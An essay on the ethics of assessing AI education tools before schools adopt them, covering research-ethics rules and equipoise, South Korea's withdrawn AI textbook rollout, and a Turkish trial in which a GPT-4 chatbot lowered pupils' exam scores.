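# Assessing the risks of AI in education before adoption, and the ethical limits on testing it on students

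## Why trying a new tool on students needs a justification

Pre-adoption risk assessment in education means looking for the harms a tool could do to students before a school or school system puts it into ordinary use. The AI tools in question are tutoring programs that adapt to a learner, dashboards that sort and group pupils for a teacher, and chat-based tutors that use large language models to write explanations on the spot. Researchers have worked on the older kinds for decades. *Toward Ethical and Just AI in Education Research* (Barnes, Danish and colleagues, 2024) lists the field's concerns about the current ones. They can give plausible but wrong answers. They can carry bias from their training data into grading and placement decisions, often faster than a teacher can check, and patterns learned from one population of students may not hold for another.

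A school can look for such harms without students, by asking experts how the tool might fail or by running it against software that imitates a student. It can also give the tool to real students and watch what happens. Any use of a tool by real students as part of their schooling is live deployment, whatever the school calls it. A pilot is a small, time-limited live deployment, and it counts as a trial only if somebody compares the outcomes with those of similar students without the tool. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the tool, which lets researchers attribute later differences to the tool.

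Watching real students use a tool gives better evidence than assessing it without them, but it exposes them to the tool's risks while that evidence is being gathered. Most of these students are children who are legally required to attend school. The rules about when such testing is acceptable come mainly from medicine and fit schools imperfectly.

### Three principles from medicine

The usual starting point is *The Belmont Report* of 1979. In 1974, Congress set up the commission that wrote it, two years after the US Public Health Service ended the Tuskegee study. In that study, the agency's researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor black men for forty years and withheld effective treatment so as not to interrupt the project.

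One of the commission's three principles, respect for persons, requires letting people who can decide for themselves do so and protecting those who cannot, or cannot yet. In practice this leads to informed consent, which needs information, comprehension and a voluntary choice. For children, a third party, normally a parent, gives permission, and the child still gets as much of a choice as he or she can manage. A child's objection should stand unless the research offers a therapy available nowhere else. Voluntary choice is a further problem in schools. The commission warned of pressure from people in authority, especially those who can impose sanctions, and the teacher who invites a class to try something also marks that class's work.

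Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and to make the balance of benefit over harm as good as possible. But finding out what is harmful can itself expose people to harm. The commission did not settle the hardest case, which is research that carries real risk for children and offers no benefit to the children taking part. Some people thought such research inadmissible, while others answered that a ban would rule out work of great benefit to later children. The commissioners pointed out that research sometimes shows an accepted routine practice to be dangerous. People tend to forget this when they treat the ordinary lesson as the safe option.

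Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. A committee should ask whether researchers picked a group because it was easy to reach or manage, as schoolchildren are. The commission wanted adults to bear research risks before children do, and held that therapies developed with public money should not go only to those who can afford them.

One of its instructions on weighing risk tells committees to ask, before approving a study, whether the researchers need human subjects at all. This applies directly to AI tools, because adults can do much of the checking of a chatbot tutor without involving pupils. For example, an adult with a syllabus can find out whether it gets quadratic equations wrong.

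### Research, practice and the space between

The commission said that research needs review by a committee and practice does not, and it distinguished the two by purpose. Practice aims only to improve the well-being of the person receiving it and has a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis to produce knowledge that applies more widely. Departing from standard treatment does not by itself make a doctor's work research, however new the treatment is.

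The commissioners saw the danger in this and advised that radically new procedures undergo formal research at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. They made medical practice committees responsible for insisting on it.

A school that gives an AI tutor to every pupil and measures nothing has only changed its teaching. A school that gives the same tutor to a randomly chosen half of its pupils and publishes a comparison has done research, and may have to go before a review committee. A whole country's rollout can also count as a change in teaching and so escape review, as South Korea's rollout of AI textbooks did.

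Tamez-Robledo (2021), in *Is It Ethical to Run Learning Experiments On Students Without Their Knowledge?*, reported an argument among education-software researchers over this question. It stemmed from an experiment by the publisher Pearson, which drew bad press for showing encouraging messages to students at randomly chosen colleges after they got a quiz question wrong. Jenessa Peterson of the Learning Agency observed that most people would have accepted either version for everybody but objected to comparing them. David Porcaro, who had worked on the experiment, called this logic "upside down" because people fear a structured test but assume that an unmeasured new feature is an improvement, even if it does harm.

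He has a point, though the Belmont Report supports it only indirectly. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because its problems might differ from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and a trial of a teaching tool across a school system looks much like a social experiment. The advice about early formal research therefore applies to schools by analogy. The analogy seems sound because the reason for the advice, that nobody yet knows what the new thing does, can apply as much to a tutor as to a drug.

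### What US law asks for

The Belmont Report sets out principles, but the binding text is the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. Fifteen departments and agencies besides HHS had adopted its core by 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Under the rule, a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve a covered study before it starts.

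*Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the federal regulation as published in the government's online eCFR, covers only research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that tests its own tutor with its own money can fall outside it. HHS once described this as a gap and suggested covering every study at any US institution that takes some federal research money, but the current text contains no such extension.

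For children there is an extra layer, in a part of the regulation that HHS calls Subpart D. Parents give permission. Children who are old enough give assent, which means an actual yes; failure to object does not count. How much else the committee must find depends on the risk:

- If the risk is minimal, provisions for assent and permission are enough, and one parent's permission can do.
- If the risk is greater but the child may benefit directly, the benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good as the available alternatives offer.
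- If the risk is greater and the child stands to gain nothing, the increase over minimal risk must be minor, the study must concern the child's own disorder or condition, and both parents must normally agree.

Research outside these categories goes to the head of the department, an expert panel and public comment. A study of a maths tutor would have difficulty qualifying under the last category on the list, which covers research into a disorder or condition the children have.

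Research legally counts as minimal risk when the expected harm is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. This threshold shifts as daily life changes. Once pupils use chatbots at home every evening, a committee can reasonably call a chatbot in class an everyday risk, whether or not using them at home benefits the pupils.

Most classroom studies never reach these categories because the Common Rule exempts research in ordinary educational settings on "normal educational practices" that are unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required content or the assessment of their teachers. The exemption extends to research with children, and it covers comparisons of techniques or curricula and most research on instructional strategies. The University of Michigan's *Tip Sheet* (2024) for researchers treats the absence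 of likely harm as a condition, so a study of an ordinary method loses the exemption if its design threatens what students learn.

A fair reading of the exemption for normal educational practices would include a familiar drill program but not a new conversational AI tutor that takes over much of the teaching. Fresno State's *Educational Settings Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines normal practices as established teaching methods, curriculum content and commonly accepted classroom management. A tutor that composes its own lessons, which no teacher has read beforehand, is hard to call established. Still, there is a case for exempting it, because schools have used tutoring software for decades and the drafters had in mind studies such as a comparison of two ways of teaching fractions.

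Committees must still judge the likely harm in advance. In the debate that Tamez-Robledo covered, Collin Lynch, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, asked how anyone can know a test is harmless before running it. A tool also becomes "normal" through use, so if enough schools adopt one without measuring anything, later research on it gets easier to exempt. The exemption's criteria concern learning and teacher assessment, and do not specifically address dependence or what a company does with a child's conversations.

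Where a study does need review, the committee can still waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. A separate waiver exists for studies of public benefit or service programs that state or local officials run or approve. It has no minimal-risk condition of its own, and public schooling arguably counts as such a program.

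Britain has no equivalent statute for classroom research. University ethics committees and funders oversee it instead, commonly referring to the British Educational Research Association's guidelines. These call for voluntary informed consent at the outset and, for children, both the child's assent and the approval of the responsible adults. In large English trials, the whole school commonly signs up, and parents get a letter allowing them to withdraw their child's data. The European Union has gone further by making consent to real-world testing a legal requirement for some AI systems.

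### Equipoise

Even when everyone has agreed to a trial, it can seem unfair that one child gets the AI tutor and another does not. Medical ethics addresses this with the concept of equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, gave the idea its present form. A doctor who believes treatment B is better than treatment A cannot in good conscience assign a patient to A at random. On a strict reading, which Freedman called theoretical equipoise, the evidence for the two must balance exactly. Hardly any trial would then be ethical, because whoever designed it probably had a hunch already and the first pair of results would upset the balance. Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, requires uncertainty in the expert community, so an investigator may firmly prefer B as long as competent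 colleagues prefer A or soon would. Before the trial starts, there must be honest professional disagreement, and the design must make it reasonable to expect that the completed trial would settle it. The trial should stop once the evidence is strong enough that no open-minded expert who saw it would still favour the weaker option, which may happen well before the planned end.

A doctor owes each patient the best available treatment, but an economist running a school trial has no such professional duty to the pupils. *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (MacKay, 2018) instead bases a duty to pupils on what governments owe their residents as a matter of justice, which includes education. Because policy trials usually need a government to run, fund or permit them, MacKay argues that they should meet a principle of policy equipoise. Under this principle, each group in a trial must get something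 that experts either know to be better than a benchmark or can reasonably rate as equal to it or better. The benchmark is the best proven policy that respects people's rights and that the government could sustain if it raised and spent its money justly.

The benchmark is what pupils ought to be getting, which may be more than they get now. If good evidence showed that tutoring by a person reliably helps pupils who have fallen behind, and the district could afford it under a fair budget, a trial of an AI tutor against nothing would wrong the children who got nothing. MacKay allows that a trial that falls short of the benchmark can be permissible on balance if no other design would do, if everyone gets something at least in equipoise with what they would have had anyway, if the better policy is not coming soon, and if the government is likely to adopt the new one should it work. MacKay holds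 that even then the trial wrongs its participants, but that the value of the research outweighs the wrong.

Withholding help from some people in a trial is easier to justify when there isn't enough for everyone. MacKay's main example is a New York programme for households about to lose their homes. In 2010 researchers enrolled 415 of them and gave help to 208. The programme was already turning away about 1,500 households a year because it lacked money, so the trial did not increase the number that went without help. A school with licences for half its classes is in the same position, and a lottery is a reasonable way to allocate them. But the shortage itself may be unjust, and a lottery does not correct that.

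In *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics?*, Picchio reviews the difficulties of applying clinical equipoise to social trials and concludes that MacKay's version of the principle avoids them. In *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, MacKay asks whether an option must be expected to win on one outcome or more than one to count as better. That question is still open, and it is pressing for AI tutors, because a tool could raise quiz scores but make pupils less patient with hard problems. Uncertainty can also remain when an intervention has worked in a small trial and officials want to scale it up, a case raised in the Transfer Project's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments*. A tutor that helped in twenty keen schools may do nothing in two thousand ordinary ones, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether it would help there.

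### The argument, step by step

With these pieces in place, the case for restricting live tests on students runs as follows.

1. A new tool exposes students to risks that nobody has yet measured.
2. Anyone who exposes people to unmeasured risk in order to learn something normally needs their free and informed agreement.
3. Children cannot give that agreement for themselves, and compulsory attendance means they cannot simply leave.
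4. Some harms are irreversible, and some may show only after the test has ended.
5. The benefit may go to later cohorts, or to the company that sells the tool, while today's students carry the risk.
6. Live testing on students therefore needs a special justification, and is acceptable only under conditions.

The strongest reason for requiring a justification is that children cannot consent for themselves. This reason weakens with age, so it applies less to a seventeen-year-old than to a seven-year-old, and it does not apply to most university students. A parent's permission can partly substitute for the child's consent, but the parent may know no more about the tool than the school does.

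People disagree about what follows from compulsory attendance. Schools impose textbooks, timetables and class sizes without asking for consent, and MacKay and Chakrabarti, in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, argue that if a government may impose a policy, it may also impose it as an experiment. They attach two conditions: the body in charge must have legitimate authority over that area of policy, and the data collection must not infringe anyone's rights. Their school example is Tennessee's class-size trial of 1985, which the state legislature authorised. The trial randomly assigned pupils and teachers in 79 schools to 128 small classes of 13 to 17 children, 101 regular classes and 99 regular classes with an aide. It ran for four years without parental consent. MacKay and Chakrabarti think this was acceptable because the state had the right to set class sizes and the researchers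 collected only data that Tennessee schools routinely collected.

An AI tutor does less well on the same test. A school authority has the power to choose one, but recording everything a child types and passing it to a company goes beyond what schools ordinarily collect, which makes the second condition harder to meet. Authority is also a problem when the vendor changes the software during term, because a vendor has no right to set education policy. MacKay and Chakrabarti would have regulations require consent wherever it is practicable, which is stricter than their theory needs, because real investigators and committees make mistakes. Others think the whole field has been too relaxed. *Involuntary experiments*, a critique of social-policy trials in former colonies, finds through a systematic review that the experimenters have been largely silent about informed consent.

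The argument from irreversible harm is strong for particular cases but shaky as a generalisation. Nobody can take back a leaked record of a child's private worries, and a term wasted before an exam is hard to make up. Jeff Dieffenbach of the MIT Integrated Learning Initiative replied, in the same 2021 debate, that most tests by education companies compare similar things and that any harm would probably be small and temporary. That is surely true of an encouraging message after a wrong answer, but it can't be assumed of a tutor that replaces a term's teaching. Any change, even a new timetable, might cause harms that appear late, so the possibility alone proves little. It carries more weight when someone can name a mechanism, such as pupils letting the software do the practice that next year's course will assume they have done.

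The claim about who benefits is the most contestable. Today's students may themselves gain from the tool. MacKay and Chakrabarti answer the complaint that later cohorts get the benefits by pointing out that governments rightly ask present residents to bear burdens for future ones, as with a carbon tax. Their answer applies to public authorities acting for the public, but not to a firm that uses pupils' conversations to improve a product it then sells back to schools.

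Testing a new tool on students is acceptable only under conditions, but it shouldn't be banned, chiefly because every new tool brings unmeasured risk into the classroom, tested or not. A ban on tests would force schools to either adopt a tool without knowing its risks or never use it, and neither protects children particularly well. Dieffenbach remarked that a teacher who chooses one way of doing a lesson over another is in effect already running an experiment, and that keeping things as they are has drawbacks too. Tests can also meet the standard of equipoise, which means that informed people really do disagree about which option is better, so no child in either group is knowingly given the worse one. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel has drawn up sixteen conditions for experiments with new technology in general.

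### One school, eight classes

Suppose an English secondary school has eight year-9 maths classes, with pupils aged 13 and 14. It gives four randomly chosen classes a new AI tutor for one term, and the other four carry on as before.

The head and governors can decide to use the tutor in lessons, because choosing teaching materials is their job. The eight teachers should agree too, since they will have to run it. Parents need to give permission for anything beyond ordinary schooling, above all the recording of their child's conversations with the software. Each pupil should then be free to say yes or no, and someone other than the maths teacher ought to ask them. Pupils who say no must have a proper lesson to go to. If a university is involved, its ethics committee must approve the plan first. If the school is acting alone, perhaps no committee has jurisdiction, and the school would do well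 to ask an outside one to review the plan. In Dieffenbach's experience, parents dislike having a child in the comparison group, and it helps to offer those children something else worthwhile.

Before the first lesson, the school should know how often the tutor makes mistakes on the year-9 syllabus, whether it hands over answers on request, how it responds to a pupil who mentions self-harm, and where the data go. Staff can find this out in a few afternoons by pretending to be pupils. They should also check that informed maths teachers disagree about the tutor's merits, and that the school is not forgoing a proven form of help it could afford.

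The plan falls short of Freedman's other requirement, that the trial be able to settle something. Researchers usually measure effects in standard deviations (SD), which reflect how far a typical student's score lies from the average. If each class has 28 pupils and a fifth of the variation in maths scores lies between classes, the variance of a class average is 0.2 + 0.8/28, or about 0.23. The standard error of the difference between two groups of four classes is then the square root of 0.23 × (1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.34 SD. With so few classes, the school could not distinguish an effect smaller than about 0.8 SD from chance, and few teaching methods have effects close to that size. Adjusting for earlier test scores might halve this threshold, but it would still be too high. The trial would therefore expose children to risk without being able to show whether the tutor improves learning. The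 school should either run the trial jointly with many other schools or call it a pilot and use it to find faults.

Stopping rules should be written down before the trial starts, and whoever applies them should have no stake in the product. A leak of pupil data or a dangerous reply to a child in distress should end the trial the same day, without any statistical test. A gap in learning is harder to act on, because a modest one at half-term is probably noise, but a very large one should also end the trial. Lynch suggests swapping the groups halfway so that every pupil gets both versions, which is fairer but makes slow effects harder to see. If the classes using the tutor end up well behind, the school will need to make up the missing teaching, so it should keep some lessons free the following term.

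## South Korea's AI textbooks: a national rollout without a trial

When South Korea's education ministry introduced AI textbooks in March 2025, the country had nearly 12,000 schools, enough to test whether the textbooks improved learning. A single school has too few classes to do this. The ministry had planned to make the textbooks compulsory. By August parliament had removed their status as textbooks, and nobody had measured their effect on pupils' learning.

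The textbooks were subscription software. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*, the program was meant to analyse pupils' work in real time, give weaker pupils extra support and set stronger ones harder material. The government also hoped families would rely less on hagwons, the private tutoring schools that poorer parents can't afford.

### From plan to withdrawal

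The ministry announced in January 2023 that the books would arrive in 2025, and a plan of 23 February put maths, English and informatics (computing) first. *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서* (2023), a research report written for the ministry by 윤, 박 and colleagues, describes the goal as the world's first full introduction of AI textbooks into public education.

According to Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, a December 2025 account of an audit by Korea's state auditor, ministry officials decided on the rollout in seven internal meetings. They held 22 forums and workshops around the time they announced the details, but never asked teachers, pupils or parents whether or when to introduce the books, or whether to make them compulsory. The ministry invited publishers to submit books in August 2023 but did not supply the technical specifications until December, so publishers had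 to redesign their systems. Between those dates, officials told publishers that every school would have to adopt the books.

The publishers invested around 800 billion won ($567 million) on that understanding. The government spent more than 1.2 trillion won ($850 million), including equipment and teacher training, according to Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. The audit gave estimates of subscription fees rising from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028. It also found that the ministry had not consulted regional education offices before telling them to pay.

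The textbooks were a flagship project of President Yoon Suk Yeol, whom parliament impeached in December 2024 after he tried to impose martial law. The opposition passed a bill to lower the textbooks' official status, but the acting president vetoed it (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*). In January 2025, with resistance growing, the ministry let each school choose for a year whether to use them.

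The launch went ahead in March, for maths and English in the third and fourth grades of elementary school and for those subjects plus informatics in middle and high schools. Students, teachers and parents soon complained of factual errors, privacy risks, more screen time and a heavier workload. Ko Ho-dam, a high school student on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems delayed all his classes and that the lessons did not match his level. Others liked the books, including Kim Cha-myung, an elementary teacher near Seoul, who said they saved time and helped struggling pupils. He also thought the government should have tested them first and introduced them gradually.

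On 4 August 2025, after the election of a president who had campaigned against the policy, the National Assembly limited the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books. Schools could still use the software as supplementary material, but funding for it no longer had a legal basis. Adoption fell from 37% of schools in the first semester to 19%, or 2,095 schools, in the second.

The dispute has continued through 2026, mostly over money. In July a Seoul court dismissed, without ruling on the merits, a suit by two publishers against the switch to voluntary adoption, according to 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026). In August the court also dismissed a suit by one of the two over subscription fees (박, 2026, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*). Publishers were cutting developers and research, according to 박's *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (2026), published in the Electronic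 Times at the end of November. One of them, Visang Education, spent 37% less on research in the first three quarters than in the same period a year earlier, although its sales and profits rose.

### Two weeks of testing

Testing before launch concerned whether the software would run. The ministry planned a month-long trial run for January and February 2025, but moved the dates repeatedly because choosing the books and agreeing on fees took longer than expected. Asia Economy's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times* reports that the final version ran from 17 to 28 February, just before term began. Regional offices were to connect 200 test accounts at once and measure the speed. Schools were to check their equipment, and teachers were to try the books out while planning lessons.

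Those checks are sensible, but none of them involves a pupil learning anything. They were not a pilot as defined earlier, because no class used the books as part of its schooling. More testing had apparently been planned. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* describes plans for pilot testing and for a quasi-experimental evaluation, which compares groups that were not assigned at random. The auditor found that the ministry had introduced the books in full without pilot operations.

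The timetable left little room for a trial. Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the rollout, told parliament that a printed textbook normally takes 18 months to write, nine to review and six to prepare for use, or 33 months in all. The AI textbooks got 12, three and three, or 18 months in all.

### What the critics saw coming

People foresaw much of the trouble. Between May and June 2024, 56,505 people signed a parents' petition that warned about screens and asked for scientific studies of children's whole development as well as their learning. In October the heads of the regional education offices sent the ministry a letter urging it to slow down. Asia Economy's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal"* reported that the letter came up in parliament. The minister offered to reconsider the subjects due after 2026 but kept the 2025 launch. A month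 later a teachers' union and civic groups sued him for abuse of authority, complaining that data protection was missing and that risks to children had been ignored.

The ministry made some concessions. It dropped Korean and home economics and postponed science and social studies until 2027, according to *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) on UNESCO's World Education Blog. It was also spending about $760 million over three years on teacher training. Yet in a union survey that December, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers called the training insufficient. The union opposed the policy and was not a neutral pollster, but such a large majority leaves little doubt that teachers were dissatisfied with the training.

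Other faults had drawn less attention but would have been easy to find. Adults could have checked the books for factual errors before any child saw them. The auditor surveyed 513 maths and English teachers at schools that had adopted the books, and 53% said one reason for not using them was that they were just digital copies of the paper textbook with little added benefit. Showing drafts to a few dozen teachers in 2024 would probably have revealed this complaint.

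The critics seem not to have expected that most pupils would hardly use the software. They had worried about dependence and too much screen time. In the schools that had opted in, an average of 60% of students never logged in between March and the end of May 2025, and only 8.1% used the books on more than ten days. Of the teachers surveyed, 85.5% had never used the books or had stopped using them.

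The publishers blame politics for the failure, and they are surely partly right. Adoption followed the electoral map, with 98% of schools in conservative Daegu adopting a book in at least one subject and 8% in liberal Sejong. A school that expects the next government to scrap a program has little reason to build lessons around it. But use was low in Daegu as well. *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 ‘강제 논란’…“실제로 쓰는 학생, 10명 중 1명뿐”* (진, 2025) reported ministry data, presented there by a lawmaker, showing that 14.2% of third-graders, 12.2% of first-year middle school students and 7% of first-year high school students logged in. A pilot in twenty Daegu schools could have shown, for very little money, that the education office's enthusiasm was not enough to get most students to use the books.

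### No measured effect on learning

The rollout produced figures for sign-ups, log-ins and opinions, but no estimate of whether pupils who had the books learned more or less than similar pupils who did not. The closest evidence is a survey by the publishers and their trade association, reported in Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025), in which more than three quarters of the teachers actively using the books found them useful. This result was close to guaranteed, because teachers who found the books useless had mostly stopped using them. The survey also came from companies defending their product in the week before the vote.

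Schools chose whether to use the AI textbooks in the 2025 school year, so those that did could not be fairly compared with those that didn't, although several reports call the year a voluntary trial or a pilot. The schools that signed up differed from the rest in politics, and probably in equipment and enthusiasm, so any gap in test scores would have reflected those differences as well as the effect of the books.

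The ministry could have avoided this by using a lottery to decide which schools started first. For example, it could have taken 400 of the 3,849 schools that had signed up by mid-February, drawn 200 at random to start in March and asked the other 200 to wait a year. If 100 pupils were tested in each school and a fifth of the variation in scores lay between schools, the same arithmetic as for the eight classes gives a standard error of about 0.046 SD. The trial could then distinguish an effect of roughly 0.09 SD from chance, whereas in the single English school with eight classes the effect had to be about 0.8 SD.

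A trial of this size might still have found no effect, because so few pupils logged in. If one pupil in ten used the software and gained 0.2 SD, the average gain across all pupils would be 0.02 SD, which is too small for such a trial to detect. That average was still the figure the ministry needed, because it was planning to pay for subscriptions for every pupil.

### Half the pupils or all of them

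A university researcher proposing that 400-school trial would normally have had to submit it to an ethics committee, even if the committee then declared it exempt. The ministry put the same software into thousands of schools without that step because it was changing its teaching and did not claim to be doing research. Officials reviewed the books before approving them, but nobody had to show that pupils would learn more from them.

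The rules therefore restrict a trial, which would expose fewer children and show whether the textbooks help them learn, but not a national rollout that exposes more children without showing this. That seems absurd, but defenders of the arrangement argue that a ministry answers to voters and a researcher doesn't. In South Korea, the ministry was held to account. Parliament asked questions, an election changed the government, a law ended the policy and the auditor reported on it. But nearly all of this happened after the money was spent, and the lawmakers who voted in August 2025 knew no more about the books' effect on learning than the officials who had ordered them in 2023.

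A ministry's aim of improving schools is also a weak reason to exempt its rollout from ethical review. Ethics committees exist because researchers have sometimes harmed their subjects in pursuit of knowledge, and a ministry that only wants better schools has no such conflict. But South Korea's ministry had to deliver a flagship presidential policy by a fixed date, and that pressure can distort judgment about as much as the wish to publish. A pupil who loses a lesson because the program crashes also loses just as much whatever the adults' motives were.

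### Do people dislike experiments?

The asymmetry may survive partly because many people share the instinct behind it. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this instinct, with 5,873 participants from three populations, across nine domains. Each participant read about only one decision. In the hospital version, a director who wants doctors to follow safety steps prints them on badges, hangs them up as posters, or randomly assigns patients to doctors with badges or with posters and compares the results. On average, participants rated the comparison as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone.

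Participants rated an experiment lowest even when they had no basis for preferring either option. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019), a blog post on the paper, describes a scenario in which a doctor prescribes "Drug A" to all his patients, prescribes "Drug B" to all of them, or randomises for a year and then chooses. The unnamed drugs were meant to rule out the obvious explanation for the low rating, that people had a favourite and resented the chance of missing it.

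Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn had reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*, six studies of how people judge experiments run by companies. People found an experiment about as acceptable as its least acceptable policy, or more so. When they accepted both policies, they also accepted the experiment, even one with deception and no consent. The three later reexamined the Meyer data in *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) and argued that the experiments should not have been compared with average ratings.

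The critics use dessert as an example. If 30% of guests can't have dairy and another 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30%, but an experiment that hands out both at random is a problem for 60%, even though no one dislikes experiments. The critics therefore argue that an experiment should be compared with each person's own least favourite option. Meyer's participants had rated only one option each, so the critics asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine scenarios. They found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings and used it to pair up the original answers statistically. The experiments then averaged 3.48 and the least favourite policies 3.44, so the aversion had disappeared.

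That result depends on the correlation. At 0.5, the worst policy would average 3.51, slightly above the experiment, though the gap is tiny either way. The hospital and drug scenarios, where the effect survived, have another weakness, which is that readers learn only in the experimental version that the doctor is unsure what to prescribe, or that the director has a second life-saving reminder and withholds it from some patients. Meyer and colleagues disagreed that their analysis needed fixing. One advantage of their design is that it resembles ordinary life, where people hear about the policy they got and seldom about the ones they didn't.

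Later work has not settled the matter. One team reproduced the original finding exactly but did not find it consistently in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the versions changed too many things at once to show why the results differed. The safest reading is that people are averse to experiments in some settings, especially where an experiment seems to reveal that a doctor is guessing, but do not dislike comparisons in general.

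Korea fits the critics' account better. The petitioners of 2024 objected to the textbooks and asked for studies, and Ko Min-jung, a lawmaker from the party that later demoted the books, wanted schools to adopt them only after pilots. Imposing the books on everyone did not protect the ministry from outrage. The petitioners and Ko already opposed the policy, so their wishes are weak evidence about the wider public, but they show that officials can't assume a trial will be less popular than a full rollout.

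### Which rules to change

The rules on trials and the rules on rollouts both need changing, but the rollout rules need it more. Looser rules for trials would not have helped in Korea, because no committee stopped the ministry from running one; the ministry had no obligation to. The auditor has since told the ministry to verify effectiveness and find problems through pilots before introducing new types of textbook, and to settle technical standards before inviting submissions. This is good advice, but it came with a finding of "caution" and does not bind the next minister as a law would.

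A binding rule should depend on how many pupils are exposed, whatever the exercise is called. Otherwise a ministry can avoid the rule by making adoption voluntary for schools. South Korea made adoption voluntary in January 2025, but this did little for pupils in Daegu, where nearly every school signed up. Above some number of pupils, the authority would have to have adults check the tool and publish the results, run a small pilot, and then bring schools in by lottery, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison. This need not have delayed South Korea's rollout much, because the ministry was already introducing the books by subject over several years and could have staged them by school as well. New York and Los Angeles moved in roughly this direction in 2026, when they paused and kept only small pilots.

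Such a rule delays adoption, and when a tool works, students miss out on its benefits in the meantime. This is a reason to keep the first steps short, but it is a weak defence of the Korean timetable, under which hardly anyone used the books.

Trials deserve lighter review only when a school authority could lawfully give either option to everybody and informed people disagree about which is better, because choosing by lottery then adds little risk. Meyer (2019), in slides titled *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, goes further and argues that organisations with captive audiences, including schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. But the lighter review should cover only the comparison. An AI textbook records what a child does, and someone independent should examine that recording whether the child is in a trial, a pilot or a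 national programme.

South Korea's education ministry is running 2,090 "lead schools" for AI and digital teaching this year, according to 황 (2026), in *최은옥 차관, 디지털미디어고 방문…AI 교육 현장 목소리 듣는다*. If it chose the next group by lottery from the schools that apply, and also tested pupils in the schools that missed out, it would have the comparison group it lacked in 2025.

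## The Turkish maths trial: an experiment that found harm

South Korea's education ministry finished its rollout with counts of log-ins but no estimate of what pupils had learned. More than a year before the Korean launch, researchers had measured how a different tool affected learning at one high school in Turkey. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some classes an AI chatbot for maths practice, then tested all the pupils without it. Pupils who had used an ordinary chatbot scored much higher in practice than pupils with no AI, but lower in the exam.

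Most of the researchers worked at the University of Pennsylvania, and the journal *PNAS* published the study in 2025. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the protocol in detail.

### Three groups of classes

The trial ran in the autumn semester of 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty ninth-, tenth- and eleventh-grade classes. Of the 839 pupils in the main analysis, 77% had two parents with college degrees and 62% had a private tutor, so the results may not carry over to poorer schools.

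The school assigns students to its ordinary classes at random. The researchers then randomly assigned each class to one of three groups, within the limits of the timetable and the 52 laptops available. They left the honours classes out of the main analysis because the school does not assign students to those at random.

- 320 pupils practised with their notes and textbook, as usual, and had no AI.
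- 242 pupils used "GPT Base", a chat window connected to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Its instructions contained the practice problem and told it to act as a tutor and follow the student's instructions carefully.
- 277 pupils used "GPT Tutor", which had the same window and the same model but much longer instructions. Teachers had supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The instructions told the model to give hints, to ask pupils for their working, and never to hand over the full solution.

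Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's maths. The teacher began by reviewing a topic the class had already studied. Pupils then worked through practice problems with whatever help their group was given. Finally, they took an exam without laptops or books, in which every question closely resembled a practice problem. Graduate students marked the papers so that teachers' expectations of their own pupils could not affect the scores. Practice and exam marks both counted towards final grades, to make pupils take the work seriously.

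### Better practice, worse exams

The table shows average scores out of 100. The score for each AI group is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool. The estimates adjust for pupils' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and grade levels.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
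| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving tutor by 127%. In the exam, pupils from the plain-chatbot classes scored 17% lower (5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD) than pupils who had never had AI.

The 17% figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 point to nearly 10, or from 3% to 30%. Before the trial, the researchers registered a simpler analysis, which compares the groups without adjustments and gives a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. Other versions in the working paper give losses of 4.1 to 6.9 points. Every version shows a loss, so the harm is probably real, but "somewhere between a tenth and a fifth" describes its size better than 17%.

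Pupils who used the tutor did no better in the exam than those without AI, although their practice scores had more than doubled. The trial also found no evidence that they did worse, but it could not rule out a loss of up to about 3 points.

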